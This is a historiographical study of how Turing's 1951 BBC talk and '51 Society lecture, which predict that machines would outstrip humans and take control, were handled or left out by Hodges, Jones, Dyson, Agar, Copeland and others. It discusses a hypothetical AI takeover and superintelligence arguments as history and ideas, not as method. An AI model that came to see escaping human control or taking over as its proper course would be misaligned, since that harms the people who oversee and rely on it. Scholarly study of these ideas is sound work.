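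The row also produced an early example of someone doubting that Turing meant what he said. About two weeks after his reply, the *British Medical Journal* printed Jefferson's lecture with an editorial that mentioned the remark about sonnets and added, "Probably he did not mean this to be taken too seriously". In the same issue Max Newman, who had brought Turing to Manchester, tried to calm things down. Newman thought the first question was whether machines could imitate anything that deserved to be called thought, rather than whether they could imitate every kind, and he expected the most promising work to be within mathematics. Turing's claim about "any one of the fields" covered by the intellect was not limited to mathematics.

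Contemporaries were still responding to the interview after the 1950 paper came out. The Manchester philosopher Wolfe Mays began his reply to the paper, *Can Machines Think?* (1952), with Turing's words in *The Times* about finding out to what extent a machine could think for itself. Hodges saw how far Turing had gone beyond his colleagues in public. He points out on his website that finding this out was not the official purpose of the Manchester laboratory, and that neither Newman nor the engineer F. C. Williams would have described its purpose this way.

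### Shelley, English humour and Frankenstein

Hodges reported such episodes and also tried to explain what sort of man would say these things. Several of his explanations come from people who had known Turing.

Jefferson made the best-known comparison. In December 1954, six months after Turing's death, he wrote to Sara Turing that her son had been childlike, unconventional and "non-conformist to the general pattern", and concluded that he was "a sort of scientific Shelley". Percy Bysshe Shelley (1792–1822) was a Romantic poet, an atheist and a political radical. Hodges calls the description apt on page 439 and adds comparisons of his own, taking details of Shelley's chaotic rooms and shrill, discordant voice from a Victorian biography of the poet.

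Elsewhere Hodges describes Turing's politics as a "primitive liberalism" with a utopian element. He considers comparing Turing to Tolstoy and Nietzsche but prefers Edward Carpenter, a late nineteenth-century English socialist who cared more about science, sex and simplicity than about organisation.

Hodges also saw an important difference between Turing and Shelley. He writes that Shelley "stormed out" of respectable society, while Turing stayed and pushed his way through the banality of middle-class Britain. Hodges thought a "grin-and-bear-it English sense of humour" muted Turing's Shelley-like qualities and the prosaic conventions of institutional science filtered them.

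On page 521, near the end of the book, Hodges gives a darker picture. Lyn Newman, Max Newman's wife, who wrote as Lyn Irvine, had compared Turing to an alchemist of the seventeenth century or earlier. To Hodges, this recalled a time when science was "nakedly dangerous", before titles and patronage had made it respectable. He saw a Shelley in Turing, but also a Frankenstein, who embodied "the proud irresponsibility of pure science". In the novel by Shelley's wife, Mary, Frankenstein is a young scientist who makes a living creature and then abandons it.

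Gonçalves objects to this way of explaining Turing. He accepts that the biography is extraordinarily rich and offers many views of its subject, but he thinks it encouraged readers to see Turing as a naive genius, a polite joker or an irresponsible scientist. All three pictures attribute what Turing said about machines to his character. If he said it because he had never quite grown up, or because he enjoyed teasing people, nobody needs to ask whether it was true or what he was trying to achieve by saying it.

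Gonçalves supports this partly by looking at who supplied the descriptions. Jefferson was an opponent who thought Turing's views dangerous, so he had a motive for calling them childlike. Turing called Jefferson an "old bumbler" who had never understood the idea of the mind as a machine. Hodges reports that remark too, so his readers learn that the two men were on opposite sides, but he still adopts Jefferson's comparison of Turing to Shelley as his own.

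The argument about "irresponsibility" is weaker. Gonçalves thinks the word echoes Trethowan, who had appealed to responsible scientists in a letter of 1949. Hodges quoted Trethowan more than a hundred pages earlier and may have remembered him, but the irresponsible scientist was such a familiar figure after Hiroshima that Hodges didn't need the letter to suggest it. Gonçalves also complains that Frankenstein belongs to a later age than Irvine's alchemist, and that Hodges left out Irvine's account of the candour and comprehension in Turing's eyes. The omission does make the portrait harsher, but the date of the literary comparison matters much less.

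They also disagree about the humour. Gonçalves points out that nobody had muted Turing, whose strong views appeared in some of Britain's most prominent media. He thinks Turing used irony deliberately to put shocking ideas to an audience that did not want to hear them. This explains Turing's jokes better than a national habit of grinning and bearing it does. But Hodges has a point about their effect. The *British Medical Journal* used the joke about sonnets as a reason to dismiss the whole claim, as one would expect if humour had muffled it.

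Turing's own words in 1951 are another test of the Frankenstein portrait. Mary Shelley's scientist works in a kind of fever and gives little thought to what his creature will do once it is alive, whereas Turing considered the consequences of his machines in both takeover passages. The charge of irresponsibility is wrong if it means that he didn't consider what might follow, but it has some force if it means that he considered it and recommended the research anyway.

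Readers can't tell these charges apart unless they have seen at least one of the two passages. Without them, Hodges's phrase suggests that Turing was too absorbed in pure science to look ahead. This is the strongest ground for Gonçalves's complaint, but it applies only to Hodges's account of the consequences of thinking machines. Hodges treats Turing's case that machines can think as an argument and examines it closely, including its weak points.

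### Hodges's later writing

Hodges returned to Turing's ideas many times after 1983, with better access to the texts each time. His short book *Turing: A Natural Philosopher* came out in 1997 in a series called The Great Philosophers. On his web page about the book, Hodges describes it as to some extent a condensed version of what the biography says about Turing's ideas, with a new view of how they developed. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose had prompted this new view by arguing that the brain does something no computer program can reproduce. About half of the book's 58 pages are Turing's own words, and much of the commentary is about the Turing machine and the Turing test, which left little space for a fuller account of the danger. The text would need to be checked for a brief mention of it.

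The case is clearer with *Alan Turing and the Turing Test* (Hodges, 2008), a chapter that Hodges submitted in 2002 to a collection on the Turing test. The takeover passages were in print by then, and he cites the 1999 publication that contains them both. He asks whether Turing's ideas about machine intelligence developed further after 1950 and answers that they seem to have done. He then describes the BBC talk as "basically a version" of the 1950 paper, apart from the new caveat about quantum mechanics, and mentions neither the talk's passage on danger nor the '51 Society lecture. The chapter is therefore an omission by this report's definition.

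Hodges concludes there that 1950 "seems to have marked the peak of his dogmatism about machine intelligence". His evidence is the caveat about Eddington and a 1954 article in which Turing said that interpreting mathematical axioms takes common sense, without adding that a machine could have it too. Both suggest that Turing had grown somewhat more cautious about whether a computer can do everything a brain does. But the passages Hodges leaves out count against this reading. In the talk, Turing set no limits on what a machine might imitate, and in the lecture he expected machines to outstrip us. He may have become less sure of one step in his argument while remaining confident of its conclusion.

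Hodges's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Alan Turing*, follows the same pattern. He first wrote it in 2002, and the current version dates from after Turing's centenary in 2012. He uses the BBC talk for its remarks on Gödel's theorem and quantum mechanics, and his list of Turing's selected works omits the lecture. In the last section he regrets that Turing left so little on his "ethical philosophy and world outlook". The ends of the talk and the lecture are two of the places where Turing came closest to writing about those subjects.

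Hodges comes nearest to the prediction on his website. On his page about the Turing test, he names "Intelligent Machinery: A Heretical Theory" and directs readers to the typescript in the Turing archive. He says the "logical consequence" of Turing's thesis is that machines "would not merely match but would surpass human abilities". Among those who took this seriously in the 2000s, he mentions the transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human limits, and the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, an American organisation founded to confront the promise and risk of powerful AI. He also says an article on superintelligence by the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives essentially the same argument as Turing's 1950 paper.

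Hodges therefore understood where Turing's thesis led. But he presents the conclusion as one that others later drew from Turing's work, although Turing had drawn it himself in the lecture named above, in the last paragraph of the typescript. A reader who relied on Hodges's summary would probably credit the conclusion to the transhumanists.

Hodges's own doubts about AI may have influenced this choice. On the same page, written or revised in 2008 or later, he doubts that anyone had made real progress towards actual artificial intelligence. If Penrose is right, computers will never fully match the human mind, and the first step of Turing's forecast will never happen. If Hodges took that possibility seriously, he would naturally have found a sentence about quantum mechanics more interesting than a warning about pigs and rats.

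Hodges has continued to add to his account of 1951. In the update, he describes how Alan Garner, later a well-known novelist, trained with Turing on the Cheshire lanes at seventeen. Turing asked him whether intelligent machinery was possible, and Garner ran on in silence for ten minutes before saying no. Hodges also expands his old comment on the BBC talk. He gives more weight to the sentence about Eddington and notes that Turing was less conclusive about Gödel's theorem than he had been a year earlier. He does not mention machines taking control. In *Forty Years On*, though, he says that the arrival of "trillionaire Artificial Intelligence" has raised new historical questions, and he plans to review every aspect of Turing's story.

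## Histories of computing, from general surveys to George Dyson and Allan Jones

Andrew Hodges had a whole biography in which to discuss what Turing said in 1951. Historians of computing have much less room for Turing, because they also have to cover Charles Babbage (the Victorian inventor who designed a mechanical computer), John von Neumann and many engineers. They choose the parts of his work that fit their story about machines. A book's theme might therefore be a fair guide to whether it includes his prediction that machines would take control. A history of hardware would leave it out, and a history inspired by Samuel Butler would include it.

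### Turing in the general surveys

*The Computer from Pascal to von Neumann* (1972) is a history by Herman Goldstine, a mathematician who worked on ENIAC, the American army's wartime computer. According to the summary in TU Berlin's *Literature Database Entry*, it covers the seventeenth century to the early 1950s, and von Neumann, Goldstine's chief collaborator, was the main source of ideas for ENIAC's successor, EDVAC. The period includes both of Turing's 1951 texts, but the book's title suggests that the story culminates in von Neumann.

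Goldstine could not have said much about Turing's codebreaking, which the British government kept secret until the mid-1970s. That left him with the universal machine of 1936 and the computer Turing designed for the National Physical Laboratory. Jones points out that none of the five speakers in the 1951 BBC series mentioned wartime codebreaking either.

Turing figures in a long argument about who deserves credit for the modern computer. The essay *Alan Turing, Father of the Modern Computer* makes the case for him by comparing two documents. Von Neumann's report on EDVAC contains little about programming or electronics, and Harry Huskey, the engineer who drew up EDVAC's first detailed hardware designs, said it was no help to him. Turing's "Proposed Electronic Calculator" has detailed circuit designs, sample programs and an estimate of the cost. A historian who wants to be fair to Turing in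 this argument will write about circuits and dates, because his views on what machines might eventually do to humanity have no bearing on who deserves the credit.

Three later surveys could draw on more sources. In *Computer: A History of the Information Machine* (1996), Martin Campbell-Kelly and William Aspray trace the computer partly to the Victorian office, and Paul Ceruzzi starts *A History of Modern Computing* (1998) in 1945 and mainly follows the American industry. Turing is likely to be a minor figure in both. In *The Universal Computer: The Road from Leibniz to Turing* (2000), the logician Martin Davis builds toward Turing, because the universal machine turned an old question about logic into the basic idea of a computer. The last chapter, "Beyond Leibniz's Dream", continues past Turing and is probably the most likely place in any of the four books for Turing's forecasts.

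None of the four can be judged until their texts or indexes have been checked. Even then, failing to mention the prediction would not always count as an omission. If Ceruzzi, for instance, mentions Turing only for the universal machine, he has left out machine intelligence altogether, not just the takeover prediction. Davis would have less excuse than Goldstine for leaving the prediction out, since both takeover passages were in print by 1999.

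### Jones on Turing's broadcast

Allan Jones's 2004 article is a better test because its subject is the series in which Turing gave his BBC talk. Jones discusses Turing's views on machine intelligence at some length, working from the BBC's own transcripts.

The passage on danger would fit Jones's aims. He values the five broadcasts for showing how the pioneers presented their work to the public, including their sense of "where developments might lead", though he doesn't claim that they significantly change the history of computing. He observes that the speakers repeatedly assured listeners their work was unlikely to lead to the "electronic brains" of the newspapers, and that Turing was "something of an exception". One might expect him to go on to discuss the end of Turing's talk, where Turing says that he can offer no grain of comfort.

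Jones concentrates instead on whether a computer could think. He quotes Turing's view that it is "not altogether unreasonable" to describe digital computers as brains, and Turing's explanation that a universal machine can replace any rival calculating machine, though not a bulldozer or a telescope. He also quotes the forecast about typed questions and answers, which Turing compared to an oral examination, and Turing's claim that a machine that did something interesting and unexpected would itself have originated something.

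Jones connects Turing's talk to the two before it through a remark by Ada Lovelace, who wrote about Babbage's planned machine in the 1840s. People usually took her to mean that a machine can do only what we know how to order it to do. Douglas Hartree, the first speaker, accepted this and said the machine carries out its instructions "literally and blindly". Max Newman had reservations, because a program of moderate length can produce operations so complex that even the programmer can't predict their course. Turing rejected the usual interpretation. He agreed that a machine can do only what we order it to do, but saw no need to suppose that we know "what the consequences of these orders are going to be".

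Jones takes this as a point about originality, because a machine can follow fixed rules and still surprise the people who wrote them. It could also be a reason for worry, since people who can't foresee what a machine will do may have trouble keeping it subservient. Neither Turing, in the talk, nor Jones makes that connection.

Jones quoted part of the sentence that leads into Turing's passage on danger, but not the passage itself. He was showing that Turing used the word "thinking" more freely on the radio than in *Mind*, and his last example is the sentence in which Turing says he has tried to explain "the main rational arguments for and against" thinking machines. Jones ends the quotation there with an ellipsis. In Turing's script the sentence goes on to the irrational arguments, which lead straight into the passage on danger. Jones must therefore have known the passage, as Hodges had.

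The only trace of Turing's prediction in Jones's article is a quotation from Martin Armstrong's review, which attributes the question "where would we be?" to people who dislike thinking machines. The article doesn't mention that Turing had asked this himself, or that he went on to talk about danger.

Jones doesn't mention Turing's warning in the closing pages either, so his article omits it entirely. In those pages he describes the public interest in computers in 1951, when visitors to the Festival of Britain could play the simple game of Nim against one. He then introduces the producer of the series, T. S. Gregory, a former Methodist minister who had become a Roman Catholic. Gregory was especially interested in philosophy and theology, which Jones thinks is probably why the debate about "electronic brains" caught his attention. The article ends with Christopher Strachey's letter to Turing.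 Jones lists in his notes where to find the script in print and online, but doesn't mention that it includes a warning.

Jones had some excuse for leaving out the passage on danger, since he was summarising five talks in about a dozen pages and warned that he could not discuss any of them in depth. But he found space to speculate that Turing's wartime work on enciphering speech had led Turing to think that speech would be especially hard for computers. The passage on danger would have taken no more room, and it bears more directly on where the pioneers thought their work might lead.

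### Dyson's history of machines and evolution

George Dyson had as strong a reason as any historian of computing to quote the end of Turing's '51 Society lecture. WorldCat's library catalogue entry for his *Darwin Among the Machines* (1997) describes the book as taking "both its title and its outlook" from an essay that Samuel Butler published in 1863. Butler, then a sheep farmer in New Zealand, later reworked the essay into the chapters of *Erewhon* about machines. According to *Perfection in grenade throwing* (1998), a review in Times Higher Education, Dyson built his story around the unresolved debate between Butler and Charles Darwin.

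That debate concerned the nature of life as well as whether machines would rule us. Gonçalves explains that Butler thought Darwin had left the origin of the first living thing unexplained. Butler reasoned that if life had developed out of ordinary matter, living things might be only very complicated mechanisms, and he asked why machines should not "ultimately become as complicated as we are". He eventually preferred the reverse argument, that all matter has something of life and mind in it. A historian can therefore discuss Butler at length while saying little about machines taking control.

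Dyson could also link Turing to evolution without using the lecture. In the 1950 paper, Turing compares the education of a "child machine" to natural selection. The machine's structure corresponds to hereditary material, changes in the machine to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to selection. Turing hoped this would be faster than evolution because the experimenter could use intelligence. Sasaki (2009), in *Review Darwin Among the Machines*, takes a similar lesson from Dyson and credits Turing with the insight that intelligence comes from accumulating "the power of small mistakes" rather than from a master plan.

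Still, Dyson could have found Turing's reference to *Erewhon* in several ways. He follows Turing to Manchester, where Turing gave the lecture, and the reviewer Tal Cohen quotes his account of how Turing could read numbers directly off the computer's screen. The lecture was printed in Sara Turing's biography and again in *Philosophia Mathematica* the year before Dyson's book. In a passage that Gonçalves quotes, which would have interested anyone looking for Butler's influence on Turing, Sara Turing also wrote that her son was particularly fond of *Erewhon* in his late teens and that it possibly "set him to think about the construction of an actual intelligent machine". Nicholas Furbank, the friend Turing chose as his literary executor, had also written a book on Butler.

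None of this proves that Dyson quoted the line. To find out, one would search his text and notes for references to the lecture or to Sara Turing's biography, especially where he discusses Butler and Turing. A reviewer at the University of York notes that Dyson named each chapter after a work on machines, life or mind and often quoted thinkers. He therefore had plenty of opportunities to quote the line.

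If Dyson did quote Turing's prediction, he probably didn't treat it as a joke, because he took the evolution of machines seriously. But he may have changed its meaning. The philosopher Peter Suber, in *Review of George Dyson, Darwin Among The Machines*, calls the book "an argument disguised as an intellectual history". Suber says Dyson argues that all intelligence is collective. Human intelligence emerges from neurons that are not intelligent themselves, and a global intelligence is now emerging from the connections among people and their machines.

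Dyson describes people as part of the new intelligence, much as neurons are part of a brain, whereas Turing describes machines separate from us that learn, overtake us and take control. Dyson's thesis fits better with an earlier sentence in the paragraph containing Turing's prediction, where the machines converse with each other to sharpen their wits.

### Masters and servants in Agar's history

Jon Agar, a historian of science and technology, found a different threat in Turing's work. *The Government Machine* (2003) traces the mechanisation of government work in Britain from the nineteenth century onwards. Penguin Random House's summary of the book gives his most surprising claim, that the general-purpose computer is "the apotheosis of the civil servant".

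The idea is easier to follow in Agar's shorter book, *Turing and the Universal Machine*. According to Simply Charly's review, its final chapter describes how the British authorities encouraged people to trust a growing state by portraying the civil service as a neutral, efficient machine suited to any task. Its staff were either generalist intellectuals or "mechanicals" who followed rules. A computer that can carry out any set of instructions resembles an ideal "mechanical".

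Turing had described a similar division in a lecture to the London Mathematical Society in February 1947, while he was at the National Physical Laboratory. He said that the people working with the laboratory's planned computer would be masters or servants. The masters would write its programs, and the servants, some of whom he assumed would be "girls", would feed it cards. In time, he predicted, the computer would take over "the functions both of masters and of servants". He thought the masters could be replaced because once any technique became routine, someone could program the machine to do it by itself.

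Turing suspected that the masters would resist, perhaps by surrounding their work with mystery and making excuses in "well chosen gibberish" whenever anyone made a dangerous suggestion. He called this kind of reaction "a very real danger". In 1947 he was therefore concerned that experts would obstruct the machines, whereas the danger he described in the BBC talk was that machines would surpass the human species.

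Gonçalves credits Agar with noticing how far Turing had blurred the line between people who give orders and people who follow them. Agar concluded that Turing had recast the computer as "a direct threat to generalist 'masters'". Agar takes Turing more seriously than writers who call him childlike or a joker, but he goes somewhat beyond Turing's words, since the masters Turing described were programmers, not senior officials. Extending the threat to officials is plausible because Turing was working in a government laboratory, whose director had told *The Times* three months earlier that the new machines would "in no way replace thought".

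In *OK Computer*, Simon Schaffer uses the same remarks to explain why clever people insist that a machine can never surprise them. Schaffer, like Agar, is mainly concerned with which people stand to lose status or work.

Turing comes close to his later prediction in the 1947 lecture. If the masters' function is to give the machine its orders, a machine that takes over this function has started to direct itself. But Turing presents this as a change in who does the work, and he doesn't say that people as a whole would lose control. Agar could therefore discuss the lecture thoroughly without mentioning either takeover passage. The phrases Gonçalves quotes from Agar are about rank, and they don't show whether Agar mentions the 1951 texts elsewhere in the book.

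### McDermott's remark and the influence of a theme

The AI researcher Drew McDermott went further. In "Level-headed", a four-page piece published in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2007, he wrote that "Turing was his own Mary Shelley". The remark reverses Hodges's comparison of Turing to Frankenstein. McDermott credited Turing both with making the creature, as Frankenstein did, and with imagining what might go wrong, as Shelley did. The AI researchers Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford had also alluded to *Frankenstein* in 1995, but to persuade their colleagues to give up the goal of building an artificial human and free themselves from "Turing's ghost".

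Gonçalves accepts that Turing thought about the future of his machines, but objects that McDermott makes Turing a dystopian writer, even though his remarks have little of the despair in Shelley's novel. The objection is fair about tone, and Turing, unlike Frankenstein, wanted to educate his machines rather than abandon them. But McDermott's comparison requires only that Turing foresaw serious consequences, which he did. It does make him sound more opposed to the project than he was.

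McDermott's remark shows that, before 2010, someone in the field could credit Turing with a warning without having chosen a theme like Dyson's. McDermott was not writing a history, though, so his remark doesn't show that historians had noticed the prediction.

A work's theme seems to be a better guide to which of Turing's texts an author uses than to whether the prediction appears. Agar was writing about hierarchy and used the lecture about masters and servants. Jones was writing about what the pioneers told the public, which should have led him to the passage on danger, but he left it out. His selection makes more sense given the narrower question he followed from speaker to speaker, which was whether a machine can do only what we know how to order it to do.

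A check of Dyson's book would be most informative if it showed that he left out Turing's reference to Butler. Dyson took his own title from Butler, so the omission would mean that a book's theme explains very little about whether it includes the reference. If Dyson did quote it, that would be weaker evidence that theme matters, because hardly any other historian of computing had so strong a reason to look for it.

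## Jack Copeland's editions of Turing (1999 and 2004)

In 1999 Jack Copeland published Turing's BBC warning for the first time, along with a corrected text of the '51 Society lecture. In 2004 he reprinted both in *The Essential Turing*, the edition that most later writers use, and called Turing's vision of the future "now hackneyed" and "comic-strip stuff". Copeland did the most to make the takeover passages available, but he was also blunter about them than Hodges and Jones, who had not mentioned the warning.

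Copeland is a professor of philosophy at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, where he directs the Turing Archive for the History of Computing, according to Big Questions Online's *Jack Copeland*. Robin Gandy, Turing's student and friend, taught him at Oxford, according to his University of Queensland profile. His interests as a philosopher and logician help explain what he chose to discuss in his introductions.

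### From the archive to a paperback

In 1990 a colloquium at the University of Sussex marked the fortieth anniversary of Turing's paper in *Mind*. The proceedings contained twenty-seven papers in two volumes. *The Legacy of Alan Turing, Volumes 1 and 2*, a review of the proceedings in Copeland's online archive, complains that nine of the thirteen papers in the second volume never refer to Turing. It says that only Donald Michie, in the first volume, paid any attention to Turing's less familiar papers. Michie had known Turing at Bletchley Park and later led AI research at Edinburgh.

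Michie was also one of the three editors of *Machine Intelligence 15* (1999), the research volume in which Copeland published "A Lecture and Two Radio Broadcasts on Machine Intelligence by Alan Turing". The paper contained the '51 Society lecture, the BBC talk of May 1951 and the radio discussion of January 1952. Copeland used a typist's copy of the lecture, which let him correct the errors in Sara Turing's version. He used Turing's own typescript of the talk, which had Turing's handwritten corrections. For the discussion he had only a BBC script that the Talks Department had not checked against the broadcast.

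The 1999 title distinguishes the lecture from the two broadcasts. By 2004 Copeland was describing the lecture as a radio presentation too, citing a June 2001 interview with the mathematician Peter Hilton, a regular member of the '51 Society's panel. Copeland seems to have learned only after the first edition that Turing had made his strongest prediction on a radio programme.

The review of the Sussex volumes cites the edition before it came out, so it gives an early idea of what the new texts seemed useful for. It uses them to show that Turing did call the imitation game a test, that he allowed the machine to use tricks, and that he was not trying to define thinking. It also cites his point in the lecture that a mathematician who finds new methods will sometimes make mistakes. The review doesn't mention machines taking control. Copeland valued the texts for similar reasons in 2004, when he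 wrote in his introduction to Turing's 1950 paper that the material unpublished until 1999 throws new light on how to understand the Turing test.

### The verdict on page 470

Copeland's introduction to the lecture runs from page 465 to page 471 of *The Essential Turing*. He discusses the prediction near the end, in a section called "The Future" that is four sentences and 81 words long. In the first sentence he says that Turing ends with a now hackneyed vision of intelligent computers that outstrip our powers and take control. In the second he refers readers to the BBC talk for "more of the same", and in the third he writes, "No doubt this is comic-strip stuff."

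The fourth sentence begins with "Nevertheless" and is as long as the other three together. In it, Copeland writes that these images reveal Turing's "profound grasp of the potential of the universal Turing machine". He points out that the only computers that existed then were minuscule, and that people had programmed them to do only the most straightforward tasks.

Copeland therefore does qualify the verdict, but mostly by complimenting Turing. He admires Turing for imagining so far beyond the Manchester computer, but he doesn't say that the prediction was plausible or that anyone should worry about it. He also calls the passages "images", as though Turing had pictured the future without giving reasons. But if the images show that Turing understood what universal machines could do, they must contain some truth, and Copeland doesn't say how much.

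The verdict is more surprising because, just before "The Future", Copeland explains how a learning machine might improve at mathematics. When it gives a wrong answer, its teacher can supply a better method, or the machine can search for one itself. Either way its program changes, so it becomes in effect a different Turing machine. Copeland concludes that the machine "successively mutates" from one proof-finding machine into another, acquiring more powerful methods.

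A machine that keeps replacing its methods with stronger ones has no obvious reason to stop at the human level, at least in mathematics. This is some of the best support in the lecture for Turing's claim that machines would outstrip us. Copeland worked out the process more fully than Turing had, but he didn't connect it with the prediction in the next section.

The only footnote to "The Future" is about Turing's attitude to the engineers who built the Manchester computer. All seven items of further reading concern Gödel's theorem or the limits of machines. Copeland doesn't mention *Erewhon* in his summary, and the book's index lists Samuel Butler only on page 475, where Turing names him. The index lists I. J. Good on two pages, neither of which discusses the ultraintelligent machine, although Copeland thanks Good in the acknowledgements for his help.

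### What the introductions discuss instead

The table shows roughly how much space Copeland gives each main topic in his introductions to the two 1951 texts, counting his quotations from Turing but not his footnotes.

| Text introduced | Topic | Words |
|---|---|---|
| '51 Society lecture | The mathematical objection and Turing's answer | 1,300 |
| '51 Society lecture | Machine learning | 400 |
| '51 Society lecture | Random elements in a learning machine | 300 |
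| '51 Society lecture | Machines taking control | 80 |
| BBC talk | Whether a computer can imitate a brain and so think | 700 |
| BBC talk | Free will | 600 |
| BBC talk | Which machines a computer can imitate | 400 |
| BBC talk | The danger from machines | 0 |

The mathematical objection gets about sixteen times as much space as the prediction. It starts from results by Kurt Gödel and Turing, which imply that any machine that never gives a wrong answer to mathematical questions will sometimes give no answer. Human mathematicians seem able to keep finding new methods for such questions, so perhaps the mind is not a machine. Copeland traces the argument from the logician Emil Post in 1921 to the philosopher John Lucas in 1961 and then to Roger Penrose. He replies that if the argument were sound, it would also rule out many kinds of machine more powerful than Turing's as models of the mind,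 and that it is hard to see what scientific account of the mind would be left.

Turing's own answer was that intelligence does not require freedom from error. People make mistakes when they try new methods, he argued, and machines should be allowed to do the same. Copeland suggests that Turing went straight from this answer to discussing machine learning because he thought learning finally defeated the objection.

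In his introduction to Turing's BBC talk, Copeland explains why free will need not prevent a computer from imitating a brain. The computer only has to behave as if it had free will, and a fully determined machine can look random to anyone who doesn't know how it works. His examples are the German cipher machines Enigma and Tunny. He also reports Max Newman's recollection that Turing was deeply convinced the real brain has a "roulette wheel" somewhere in it.

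Copeland then asks what Turing meant by saying that a digital computer can replace any rival calculating machine. This sounds like the Church–Turing thesis, that a universal Turing machine can do any work that a human clerk can do by following fixed rules with pencil and paper. But Turing's claim on the radio was about machines rather than clerks. Copeland suggests that Turing might have meant desk calculators, analogue devices and electronic machines such as Colossus and ENIAC, or else any machine that does what a rule-following clerk does. This matters because a brain could be another kind of machine, one that a digital computer might not be able to imitate.

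Like Jones, Copeland used the talk to pursue a question he was already working on. His recommended reading includes his own work on free will, on whether machines can think, and on the difference between narrow and wide theories of the mind as a machine.

This is defensible, because an editor has to explain what readers can't follow unaided. The length of the commentary on a passage therefore partly reflects how difficult the passage is. Most people need help with Gödel's theorem, whereas Turing's remarks about pigs, rats and switching off the power are clear.

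But difficulty doesn't fully explain what Copeland chose to discuss. He ends his discussion of the BBC talk with a short section, "Other Notable Features", in which he praises Turing's "glorious analogy" between programming a brain and writing a treatise on family life on Mars. That analogy is no harder to understand than the danger. His introduction to the 1952 discussion includes a section called "Turing's Predictions", which is entirely about the imitation game. He corrects writers who reverse Turing's 70 per cent forecast and say Turing expected machines to deceive the interrogator that often. He also works out that "at least 100 years" from 1952 means 2052 or later. He doesn't mention Turing's thousand-year limit for the danger, or the prediction that machines would take control.

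Copeland's introduction to Turing's 1950 paper has a similar gap. He counts nine objections in the paper and says Turing's discussion of them fills nearly half of it, but he names only the mathematical one and so says nothing about the "Heads in the Sand" objection. He also quotes Gandy's memory of Turing reading parts of the paper aloud, "always with a smile, sometimes with a giggle". Gandy thought Turing had written it as propaganda, to persuade people to take intelligent machines seriously. Both remarks are relevant to whether Turing was joking in 1951, since he evidently enjoyed making a case that he believed.

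### Gonçalves's objection

Gonçalves complains that Copeland gave the 1951 remarks "very short shrift". He quotes the verdict and concludes that Copeland "seems to have suggested" reading them as childish comedy. He notes that Copeland was writing in the early 2000s, when AI was less prominent in public debate and machine learning did not yet dominate the field. Gonçalves thinks Turing was making a serious point through satire, aimed especially at intellectuals who feared for their position.

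Gonçalves is right about the short shrift, as the table shows, but his charge of childish comedy is much weaker. He ends his quotation at "comic-strip stuff" and leaves out the sentence beginning "Nevertheless", so his readers see the concession without the point Copeland was making. A writer who says "no doubt" and then "nevertheless" normally means to emphasize the second point.

He also seems to misread the phrase "comic-strip stuff", which most naturally means lurid popular fiction, since many comic strips are adventure stories with robots and mad scientists. Copeland doesn't say in this passage that Turing was joking. That reading is closer to Diane Proudfoot's, who, according to Gonçalves, sees gentle mockery in Turing's remarks. Copeland complains that the idea had become a cliché, though this still softens it.

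The complaint was reasonable as a remark about the idea's reputation in 2004. Audiences had by then seen *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*, and a reader could easily have taken Turing's last paragraph for another version of the same story. By saying "now hackneyed", Copeland allowed that the idea might have been fresher in 1951. If anything this was generous, because Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, in which robots destroy humanity, had been available in English since 1923.

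Copeland never says that machines will not take control, and he gives no argument against the prediction. But he calls it "comic-strip" five pages before readers reach it, which suggests that it doesn't deserve an argument. A hackneyed idea can still be true, and Gonçalves has the stronger case on this point. Copeland examines the mathematical objection step by step and finds a weakness in it. Turing leaves out the step from machines that are cleverer than people to machines in control, and Copeland could have questioned it in the same way.

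Copeland's best defence is that he printed both takeover passages in full, so that anyone who disagreed with him could check them. Gonçalves checked them, and quotes both from Copeland's edition.

### The biography of 2012 and *The Turing Guide*

Logos' *B. Jack Copeland, Turing* notes that Oxford University Press published Copeland's later biography, *Turing: Pioneer of the Information Age*, for the centenary of Turing's birth. A biography for general readers is a better test of his judgement than an edition, because he could choose which of Turing's ideas to include instead of explaining one text at a time. To find out whether he kept the verdict, one would check his account of the 1951 broadcasts and the index entries for Butler and *Erewhon*.

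The available evidence about how Copeland's 2012 biography treats the prediction is mixed. Gonçalves reports that on the first page Copeland sums Turing up in three words, "humour", "courage" and "isolation", and describes his sense of humour as "impish, irreverent, and infectious". An author who begins like this might well treat the prediction as one of Turing's jokes. But Gonçalves was looking for writers who made light of the prediction, and he took his example from the 2004 edition, not the biography. If Copeland had repeated "comic-strip stuff" in 2012, Gonçalves would probably have said so. He might also have mentioned a clear change of mind, so perhaps Copeland said little on the subject either way.

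*The Turing Guide* (2017), a collection for general readers, provides firmer evidence. Copeland was its leading author and contributed to sixteen of its forty-two chapters. In *Only Human*, a review of the book, Kjos-Hanssen (2018) reports from its biographical part that Turing thought we should expect the machines to take control. Kjos-Hanssen, a mathematician, took the prediction seriously enough to wonder whether it counted against Turing's reputation as a hero, since Turing might have hastened the day when machines make people irrelevant. He doesn't say who wrote the passage, so we can't tell from the review whether Copeland himself had changed his mind.

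## Two histories by AI researchers: Margaret Boden (2006) and Nils Nilsson (2009)

By the end of 2004, Turing's remarks about machines taking control were available in paperback. Two AI researchers, each with about fifty years in the field, then published long histories. Margaret Boden's *Mind as machine* (2006) covers cognitive science, and Nils Nilsson's *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence* (2010) covers AI itself. Nilsson had finished a web version of his book by September 2009.

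Nilsson almost certainly leaves the prediction out. He presents Turing as the man who foresaw machines as intelligent as people, and he begins his discussion of machines more intelligent than people with I. J. Good in 1965. Boden may leave it out too, but this is less certain. She gives Turing more than thirty pages, but none of her headings about him concerns what thinking machines might do to people.

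### Boden's thirty pages on Turing

Boden's *Mind as Machine: A History of Cognitive Science* (2006) covers a field that tries to understand the mind by modelling how it works, and that draws on psychology, neuroscience, AI, linguistics, anthropology and philosophy. Müller (2008), in *Review of Margaret Boden, ‘Mind as Machine’*, put the two volumes at about a million words and the bibliography at more than 4,000 entries. He thought Boden seemed to have read almost everything important. Unlike Allan Jones, she had ample space for another paragraph of Turing.

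Boden discusses Turing in five parts of her book. The last column of the table lists the work by Turing that each part most likely draws on.

| Pages | Boden's heading | Probable source in Turing |
|---|---|---|
| 158–160 | Turing's invisibility | His computer designs of the 1940s |
| 169–182 | The Turing Machine; From Maths Towards Mind | The 1936 paper and his first ideas about machine intelligence |
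| 886–887 | Turing and connectionism | The 1948 report |
| 1261–1268 | Turing's Biological Turn | His 1952 paper on how embryos take shape |
| 1346–1356 | Turing Throws Down the Gauntlet | The 1950 paper |

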